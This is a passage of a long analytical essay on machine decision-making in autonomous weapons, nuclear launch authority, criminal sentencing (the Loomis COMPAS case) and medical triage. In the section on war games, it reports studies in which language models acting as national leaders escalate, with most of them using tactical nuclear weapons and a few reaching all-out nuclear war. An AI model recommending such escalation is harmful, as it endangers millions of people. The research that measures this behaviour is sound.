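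Supporters of autonomous weapons usually say that accurate machines would kill fewer civilians. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use the machines in the same places as they now use soldiers, and equally often, which is like assuming that cruise missiles would only replace spears. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack will kill more civilians by mistake if armies use it three times as often. Its owner could also use it to kill civilians on purpose.

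Russell has therefore come to think that the early focus on accidental targeting was "a strategic mistake". When Human Rights Watch recruited him in 2013, its letter raised the possibility that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns. Better software could solve that problem, but it would not prevent a deliberate massacre. Rosert and Sauer also want campaigners to stop basing their case on machines' mistakes, but they would put dignity first, whereas Russell told the Lords, "It is not an ethical issue; it is a common-sense issue." He seems to mean that people can oppose selling weapons of mass destruction in supermarkets without a theory of what machines should be allowed to decide.

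His first suggestion to Human Rights Watch sounded more concerned with principle. He proposed a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. Such a code would apply to a single careful robot as much as to a swarm.

### A minimum weight

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered a treaty that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, so that states could build large autonomous weapons but not small ones designed to kill individuals. Russell has mentioned 5 or 20 kilograms as a possible minimum payload. Either would rule out the Turkish Kargu, a drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive. Its maker advertised its ability to recognise faces. The Harpy, which carries about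 23 kilograms, would be legal.

The model for Russell's limit is the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, which states adopted in St Petersburg in 1868. It bans explosive or incendiary projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. It is a good precedent for writing a weight into a treaty, but it was meant to spare each victim needless suffering, whereas Russell's limit would address how many victims there could be. The signatories reasoned that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, and that a bullet that explodes inside a man adds to his suffering for no military gain.

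The compromise is meant to let the great powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* in 2019 that he wasn't too worried about swarms of robot tanks. A new American tank cost around $9 million, and there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. Submarines, meanwhile, operate where there are few civilians.

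A treaty of this kind would regulate factories rather than software, which Russell thinks nobody can contain. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he estimated that a single drone able to find a particular person in a building would take a few months to make. A ban wouldn't stop someone from building a few, but a few drones aren't a weapon of mass destruction, and human pilots would probably fly them better. Inspectors would look for mass production. To stop manufacturers from converting piloted drones into autonomous ones with a software update, Russell suggests requiring a physical gap between a drone's computer and its firing circuit. Inspectors could also check that there were enough control stations for the number of drones.

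Russell still calls the compromise far from ideal, because it would concede "the principle that machines can decide whom to kill". Part of his worry is practical, since manufacturers would press for ever smaller weapons and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple, so a treaty that gave up the principle might also fail to maintain its weight limit. Someone who found the principle itself unconvincing could still accept this argument for defending it, because the argument rests on the principle's effects.

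For someone who accepts the dignity argument, the compromise has a more basic fault, because it would allow a robot tank to hunt infantry with its machine gun and choose each victim by itself. The ICRC's proposal would forbid that, since it restricts what a weapon may target rather than how much it weighs. A minimum weight would satisfy people who fear only swarms, but it would do little to address the objection that machines shouldn't choose whom to kill.

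### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones massacre students and members of Congress. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons, replied that the technology was real but the scenario was unrealistic. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed: governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence against them works, governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can organise very large attacks. Scharre called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He said that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. He also thought that the parts for a crude autonomous drone were already too common for any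 ban to keep them from terrorists.

*Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Russell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) answered that mass production had already begun with the Switchblade, a small American drone that was built to kill people but still needed an operator. The US Air Force had also flown a swarm of 103 tiny unarmed drones, released from three fighter jets. On defences, the paper cited the Blitz, when Britain had every reason to find a way to stop German bombers, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. On funding, the paper put the 2015 budget of the Islamic State (ISIS) at $2 billion.

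The comparison with the Blitz shows that wanting a defence badly doesn't produce one quickly, but not that small drones are as hard to stop as night bombers were in 1940. Chicken wire is a limited defence because it protects windows but not people in the street. Weaver, a computer security researcher, called defending cities a hard research problem, partly because police can't use secret military equipment all over a city.

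Soon after an armed group sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018) predicted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that such groups would launch larger attacks with more autonomous drones. But he doubted that their attacks would ever reach the scale of mass destruction.

The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of both positions. Russell was right about production, as Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, though these were mostly piloted and meant for the battlefield, not for massacres. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled across the country in trucks. This looks much like the container scenario, but a state agency took about a year and a half to prepare it. President Zelensky said every drone had its own operator,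 which is the limit Russell expects autonomy to remove.

The record on defences partly supports Scharre. On the night of 6–7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine, and the Ukrainian air force reported stopping 747 of them, or 92%. Most of the Russian drones were much larger than those in the film and flew towards fixed targets, and Ukraine had had three years of practice. A city without that experience would do worse. Even if a defence stopped 92% of a swarm of a million, 80,000 drones would get through, and a defence that can stop 747 in a night may not be able to stop 920,000. Autonomy can also help defenders. Fortune (2023) reported that fully autonomous drones were already protecting Ukrainian energy sites from other drones.

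Scharre's strongest point is still his doubt about terrorists, since states carried out the big attacks of 2025. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on terrorists, because a government that wanted to get rid of a minority could buy the weapons legally.

### War by false alarm

Autonomous weapons could also start a war that nobody wanted. Suppose one country's system mistakes an exercise for an attack and fires. The other country's system correctly identifies the incoming missiles as an attack and fires back. After that first error, both systems work as designed. Russell compares this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

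Requiring a person to confirm the attack before anything fires would help, but there may not be time. If an attack could destroy most of a country's defences before anyone could confirm it, the country's generals will want a system that responds by itself, and that system will respond just as fast to a false alarm. Swarms have a similar weakness. Kallenborn points out that if drones share what they detect, one drone's mistake can spread to all 10,000.

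Even a very low error rate can be frightening in a system that warns of nuclear attack. A system that checks its sensors once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years is about 65%.

Russell credits human involvement with preventing several Soviet launches in response to false alarms. In the best-known case, in September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A programmer could give a machine the same rule, though the story is often told as one about human conscience. But software might not be able to come up with such a reason if nobody had thought to program it.

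### Who decides on a nuclear launch

A single decision to use nuclear weapons could kill millions, without a swarm. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of that decision. This was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement wasn't a treaty, and it didn't define control or include a way to check compliance.

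*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some such commitment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to retaliate, and a weak state that was losing ground might want something similar.

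These promises also allow AI to advise on a launch, since a president who launches on a language model's recommendation has still made the decision. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had gone further than the Lima statement, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises an earlier commitment to a human in the loop for leaving out advisory systems.

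### War games with language models

Researchers have begun to test what such an adviser might recommend. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of invented countries while another model described the results of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

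Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time each turn. Each announced what it would do, then chose its actual move from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew this had happened.

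Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

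Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead asked eight models for a single decision in each of 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and could do nothing, threaten force or use force, either conventional or nuclear. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about these crises, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

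The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap may come from an opponent who also escalates and a game that must have a winner. Neither study had people play under the same conditions, so neither can show that the models are more dangerous than presidents.

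The models' answers also change easily, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a reliable adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models an identical history of a crisis and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

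The stakes are enormous, but these objections are about performance and would disappear if a model gave consistently good advice. Companies have already replaced most of the models in these studies with more capable ones.

### Would a safer machine be acceptable?

If someone showed that a machine was less likely than a president to start a nuclear war by mistake, most of the reasons people publicly give for human control would be much weaker. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists the stakes and the speed, opacity and unpredictability of such systems, which are all concerns about what might go wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* even grants that delegating the decision to AI could make it more rational.

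A defender who cares only about consequences could still keep the rule, for at least three reasons. One is that such a thing would be hard to show. A state would need about 300 years without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The human record doesn't prove safety either, because even with a 3% annual risk, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance of getting through the past 75 years without a mistaken launch. Simulations can supply more data, but judging by the war games, their results depend heavily on deadlines and wording.

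Even a machine that never misread a radar screen would be dangerous, because it would never refuse an order to launch. Automation could also make nuclear threats more tempting. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares an automated threat to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. In the paper's survey experiment, automating the threat raised people's expectation of an accidental launch by over 13 percentage points. The paper leaves open whether people are right about this, and notes that their fear might help the side making the threat.

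An intrinsic objection would have to hold even if the machine lowered the total risk of nuclear war, including deliberate war and reckless threats. Anyone who cared only about consequences would then have to let the machine decide. Refusing would mean insisting that a person make any decision that kills millions, even if this made those deaths more likely. Some defenders of the rule probably do believe this, but governments haven't had to say whether they do, because no such machine exists.

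If always keeping a human in charge raised the yearly chance of a war that killed 100 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, the rule would cause an average of 100,000 more deaths a year.

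## Criminal sentencing by risk score and by machine judge

Sentencing is a better test than nuclear launch of whether people object to machine decisions as wrong in themselves, because a single criminal sentence can ruin a life but does too little harm for scale to explain the objection. Courts also publish their reasons, so anyone can see which objections the judges accepted.

### The score in the Loomis case

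The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included a score from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed for prison and probation staff.

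COMPAS compares a defendant with earlier offenders, using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It then rates three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime, and his record under supervision. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

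He asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. One was that Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. This is mostly a performance objection, since there would be little to check if the score were always right. Someone might still think that defendants should see all the evidence against them, even when it is correct, but that principle applies equally to evidence produced by people. In 1977 the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence partly because the judge had relied on a confidential report written by people.

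The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis could see his score and could correct the answers to the 21 questions listed with it, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). This reply is weak because a wrong weight in the formula can do as much damage as a wrong answer, and Loomis could check only the answers.

He also claimed a right to be sentenced as an individual rather than as a member of a group. COMPAS, like Louisiana's TIGER, estimates how often people with similar histories reoffend. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a bad record on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A perfect score would flag only people who went on to commit violence, so this complaint too is partly about how well the tool performs.

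Many people think a sentence should be based on what the offender did, so they would object to sentencing Loomis on even a perfect forecast of what he would do. The court partly agreed. It called risk a poor guide to the length of a sentence and quoted scholars who say that nobody should serve more time than they morally deserve. The same objection would apply to a judge who added two years because of a psychologist's hunch, so it is an objection to sentencing by forecast, whether or not a machine makes the forecast.

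Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS considered his sex. He objected to this even if it made the score more accurate, and cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. His complaint would stand even if the score were more accurate or the total harm smaller, so the answer to both the perfect-performance question and the small-harm question is yes. But a human judge who gave men longer sentences would face the same complaint, so a yes to both questions can identify an objection of principle without establishing that the principle concerns machines.

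The court answered that using sex made the score more accurate, which benefits defendants too. That would be a good reply to a performance objection, which Loomis hadn't made. He also hadn't claimed a breach of equal protection, the basis of the beer case, and the court found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

### What the court allowed

All seven justices upheld the sentence. Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own.

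Any report that includes a score must also include a written warning that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning must add that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers didn't intend it for sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had made this last point himself.

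These limits are hard to apply. The court lets judges use a low score to divert a defendant from prison to an alternative. If one of two otherwise identical defendants avoids prison because of a low score, the other goes to prison because of a high one, which is what the court meant to forbid. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. The sentencing judge said after the sentencing that Loomis would have got the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but it is difficult for anyone, including him, to know.

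Apart from the point about desert, the court's reasons mostly concern how well COMPAS works. The court wrote that better tools may come along and that its concerns "may very well be alleviated in the future". It wouldn't expect better software to help if it thought machines had no place in sentencing. The justices also knew little about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson recalled that they had repeatedly asked both sides and got few answers, after the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She also cited a study in which a model that used only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

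### ProPublica and unequal errors

Less than two months before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that 45% of black defendants who didn't reoffend over the next two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who didn't reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

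Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 70% of people with a high score reoffend and 30% of people with a low score do, whatever their race. If 500 of 1,000 people in one racial group reoffend, then 500 must have high scores, and 150 of those won't reoffend. That is 30% of the 500 people in the group who don't reoffend. If only 400 of 1,000 people in a second group reoffend, then 250 must have high scores, and 75 of those won't reoffend. That is 12.5% of the 600 who don't reoffend. A given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score in the first group.

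Kleinberg and Raghavan, who later formalised the worry about monoculture, proved with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan that no imperfect score can satisfy both sides if two groups reoffend at different rates. A perfect score could, because it would never give a high score to someone who was not going to reoffend. The dispute is therefore about how accurately the score predicts. However, the data record arrests rather than crimes, so a score could match the data perfectly and still be unfair to people who live where there are more police. That fault lies in what the score is designed to predict, and a better target would fix it.

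In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people before trial for what they might do has long troubled philosophers, partly because it doesn't respect the accused as agents who can still choose to obey the law. Narayanan thinks the argument over error rates has crowded out questions like this one. He is probably right, but the question isn't specific to machines, since judges were denying bail on instinct long before risk software existed.

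### Blame from a machine

An intrinsic objection to machine sentencing has to explain why the judge should be a person. The philosopher Antony Duff's view of punishment as a form of communication offers one possible explanation. On this view, a court that convicts a burglar tells him, on the community's behalf, that he did wrong. The court uses the sentence to convey how wrong it was, hoping he will come to accept this and make amends. Not everyone can deliver such a message. An accomplice in the burglary could describe the crime accurately but would be in no position to blame him for it.

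Duff was writing about human courts, but his argument extends to machines. Even if a machine were right about what a burglar deserves, its verdict wouldn't be blame, because the machine has no home that could be burgled, isn't bound by the criminal law, and doesn't belong to the community on whose behalf the court condemns him.

A judge who adopts whatever sentence a risk score indicates belongs to the community, but can tell the burglar only that people like him often reoffend, which isn't blame. If the software instead recommended a sentence based on the gravity of the crime, and the judge read its reasons and agreed with them, the judge could honestly tell the burglar that he deserved it. Judges already do something similar when they follow sentencing guidelines. Duff's argument requires a judge who understands and endorses the sentence, but it still allows extensive use of software.

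A machine that decided alone would be harder to object to if it always reached the deserved sentence and explained it clearly. Its supporters could say that the community blames the offender, since it passed the law and chose the machine, and that the machine only communicates that blame. But someone has to judge the offender before there is any blame to communicate. The legislature has condemned burglary in general, but nobody has considered this particular burglar, and it is odd to say that a community blames a man whom none of its members has thought about.

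An officer can be responsible for an attack without knowing who the victims will be, which weakens arguments against autonomous weapons. That reply is less convincing for sentencing because, if Duff is right, punishment, unlike killing, has to communicate something to the person it is done to. If Duff is wrong, and prisons exist only to deter crime and confine dangerous people, it shouldn't matter who or what sets the sentence. The argument against machine sentencing also applies only to convictions and sentences, not to bail or refund claims, because a court can deny bail or a refund without blaming anyone.

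### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be liable to have such decisions made about them. A juror can look at the defendant and think, "There but for the grace of God go I." A machine can't be put on trial, so they suggest that it shouldn't judge people until it can be a defendant too. They don't rely on the more common argument that people should stay in the loop to catch machines' mistakes, because they expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves".

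This objection is intrinsic, but many human judges also could never face the kind of judgment they make, and so fail the same test. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a 60-year-old judge can't be tried in a juvenile court. A judge who adopts every risk score without thinking passes the test, because the same software might one day assess the judge, even though sympathy for the defendant played no part in the sentence. One could also apply the test to the legislators who introduced a machine judge. They made the important decision, and they would be subject to its results if they had to appear before the machine for drunk driving.

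Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more generally that reversible roles matter because of the ends they serve, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, judges may be less cruel if they know they could one day be on trial themselves. A machine with no inclination to cruelty wouldn't need that discouragement.

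*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that being able to imagine oneself in the dock makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. The argument has some merit, because if software shortens the sentence of everyone who meets certain conditions, those people receive what the rule gives them, which isn't quite mercy. How much a court would lose by using such software depends on how human judges use their discretion.

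### Discretion in Virginia and in language models

Virginia gives judges risk scores in some felony cases and explicitly tells them that the scores are supposed to reduce the prison population. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But incarceration didn't fall overall, and there was no detectable gain in public safety. An earlier version of the paper adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

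Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, although young people are especially likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac connect this to a long-standing practice of giving young people lighter sentences because judges consider them less to blame. Someone who wants scores to prevent crime may see this as a failure to follow the evidence. On Duff's view, the judges were doing their job, since how much blame a 19-year-old deserves is a separate question from how likely he is to reoffend. But the study also found racial disparities in both the scores and how judges applied them, so discretion didn't only benefit people with a good claim to leniency.

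Experiments with language models suggest what courts might be like without that kind of discretion. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the human judges, but precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o did the opposite, and changing the prompt didn't make it behave more like a human judge. In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident, while federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

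The machines did better if good performance means following the law. But neither experiment involved sentencing, where the law often allows anything from probation to many years in prison. There may be no correct sentence to compare with the model's. The human judges' sympathy may be the kind of mercy that Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want to protect. It may also be favouritism, because the details that made the war-crimes defendant sympathetic were irrelevant to the legal question, and anyone who defends human judges for their mercy has to accept some favouritism too.

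### The robot-court experiments

A defendant might feel that a machine hadn't listened, even if its decision was good. In April 2026, The Nation complained that robot judges are "not deliberating; they're just computing", and can't reproduce the feeling of having someone hear your argument. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans share this view.

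Each participant read one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one version, John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he asked for bail after the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, a bank teller had died of a heart attack while John was robbing her, and he faced between five and fifteen years for manslaughter. The decision always went against him. The experimenters varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision process could be followed using a simple flowchart. At an algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed what he said. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. A second, larger experiment used only the bail story.

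| Average change in the fairness rating | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is understandable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together added about 0.58 points, the same amount that using an algorithm subtracted. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in practice because courts may be able to provide machine hearings when no human judge has time for one.

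But holding a hearing didn't narrow the gap between the algorithm and a human judge who also held one. In the bail experiment, the gap was 0.52 points when neither held a hearing and 0.65 when both did, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was also about 0.2 points wider for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera refund, as one would expect from Duff's argument, but this too could easily be chance.

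To explain the gap, the experimenters also asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the chance to speak for only 2%. These shares depend on a strong statistical assumption that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, most of the gap comes from performance objections and would shrink as people came to trust the machines.

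Participants had read that the algorithm was highly accurate, but many evidently didn't believe it, so they weren't answering the perfect-performance question that the experimenters had in effect asked. Almost 30% of the gap remains unexplained, and some of that may be a conviction that a person should judge John however well a machine does it. A hearing can also seem fair without being fair. Chen and colleagues warn that courts could hold long hearings before a machine even if those hearings did nothing to change the outcome.

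### One score for a whole state

In 2012, Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its risk assessment tool for the entire state. Suppose such a score overstates the risk of people who were first arrested young, and as a result 2,000 of them a year get three extra months in prison. That adds up to 500 years of undeserved prison time annually. Human judges may well make larger mistakes, but some are too harsh and others too lenient, so their errors partly cancel out and change the state's total prison time less.

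A shared score can also harm the same person more than once. Northpointe intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and it also rates the risk of misconduct before trial. A mistake in the formula could therefore count against someone at bail, sentencing and parole. Officials at the later stages might take the earlier decisions as independent confirmation that the person is dangerous.

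But a shared score is easier to investigate. ProPublica could compare thousands of defendants because the same program had scored them all. Mullainathan, quoted by Chen and colleagues, points out that nobody can reliably test a judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. Anyone with access to the software could run this test on a score in an afternoon, and a single correction would reach every courtroom that used the score.

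This advantage matters little if nobody checks. Four years after Wisconsin adopted COMPAS, no one had completed a study of its accuracy there, and the trade secret made independent checks harder. Some errors are also hard to detect. If a judge imprisons a harmless person because of a high score, that person has no chance to prove the score wrong by staying out of trouble. The easiest mistakes to notice are low scores for people who go on to commit crimes, so officials under public pressure may keep making the formula harsher.

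AI in the courts could also have large effects without making any errors. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman predict that it will encourage a move towards "codified justice", which prioritises standardised results, and away from "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretionary moral judgement. Machines in every courtroom might change what lawyers and the public expect of justice, though a machine in a single courtroom would hardly do so. Like fears about misuse, this worry would remain if the machines performed perfectly but not if the harm were small, although it could come true without any misuse.

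### What courts would have to do

The written warning that Wisconsin requires is a fairly weak response to performance objections. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the defendant being sentenced. A court that took these objections seriously would refuse to consider scores until someone had tested the tool on local defendants, and would let the defence examine the formula. If the tests went well enough, the court would have no reason on these grounds to keep a human judge.

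Someone who accepts Duff's argument would want a judge to listen to the defendant, decide the sentence and be able to explain why the defendant deserves it, however accurate the software had become. Wisconsin's rule that judges must give independent reasons comes close to this, though the court adopted it mainly to stop judges from giving an unreliable score too much weight. The judge could still use software to find similar cases or to set the conditions of probation. A strict believer in role-reversibility would also bar machines from deciding guilt, while someone who thinks the principle can be outweighed might allow them to if human judges were convicting many more innocent people than machines would.

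To guard against a shared mistake, someone has to monitor results across the state, try out new versions of the formula in a few counties first, and have the power to withdraw a bad one. No individual judge can do this. The Wisconsin court wrote in the warning to judges that risk tools need constant monitoring, but it didn't order anyone to do it. Correcting a formula also helps only future defendants. People already in prison because of the old one would each need a new hearing.

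## Medical triage and the allocation of scarce care

Triage means sorting patients when there isn't enough care for everyone at once. A surgeon with one liver and two dying patients can save only one, whereas a judge can be lenient to one defendant without lengthening another's sentence. Somebody loses out whether a person or a machine does the sorting, so anyone who objects to the machine has to consider who would lose out if a person decided.

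Hospitals use software to sort patients in at least three ways. In an emergency department, staff rank patients by urgency, often on a scale from one to five. They treat everyone eventually, so a mistake delays care, though for some patients an hour's delay is fatal. When hospitals allocate organs or intensive-care beds, the patient ranked second may never get one. Hospitals and insurers also select patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. Those not selected keep their ordinary treatment and may never hear of the programme.

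Two main reasons support the view that leaving these choices to a machine is wrong in itself. One is that whoever decides which patient may die should be able to answer for it to the family, and a machine can't answer to anyone. The other is that every patient has a claim to individual consideration, which is also what Loomis wanted from the court in Wisconsin. Duff's argument about blame doesn't apply, because a doctor who gives a liver to someone else isn't blaming anybody.

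### Scores that people work out by hand

Doctors have relied on points and formulas for decades. They measure how deeply unconscious a patient is by adding up points for how the patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. Before 2018, British liver patients competed for transplants mainly within their own region, and doctors used a formula based on a few blood tests to estimate how badly each patient needed one. Anyone with a calculator and the test results could have applied the formula.

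The complaint that a machine's score ignores the individual is an objection to fixed rules rather than to machines, so someone who accepts that formula can't reject the score for that reason alone.

An allocation rule can disadvantage a group of patients even when no AI is involved. The UK's rules used to put children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Children waited five times as long as adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, announced it would give children much higher priority.

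An objector could still accept the old formula and reject newer software. A committee chooses what counts in a simple rule and can defend its choices, and families can see what to complain about. When a model takes its weights from data, perhaps nobody decided that a given fact should count against a patient. This argument is better than the appeal to individual consideration because it explains what is different about the newer systems. But it concerns how people adopt a rule, and a committee could also adopt a model after checking how it would treat different kinds of patient. According to a BMJ medical ethics blog, one advantage of algorithms is that they force people to state their values and how much weight each one gets.

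Fixed rules can also allow for individual cases. In the United States, a transplant team that thinks a patient's score understates the urgency can ask a national board for an exception and appeal if the board refuses, as UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains. This is probably the best compromise available, but every exception moves another patient down the list, and no one represents that patient at the hearing.

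### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Because the programmes are expensive, software is used to choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also knew what the software was designed to predict, which outside researchers seldom do.

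The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme, and asked the doctors of others in the top 45% to consider it. The software didn't use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure and kidney disease were also worse.

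The designers had used cost as a stand-in for need, so the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Sicker people do usually need more treatment, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. The software rated Black patients as less needy because they had received less care.

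The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Predicting cost perfectly would not have removed the bias, much as a perfect forecast of arrests could still be unfair to people in heavily policed areas.

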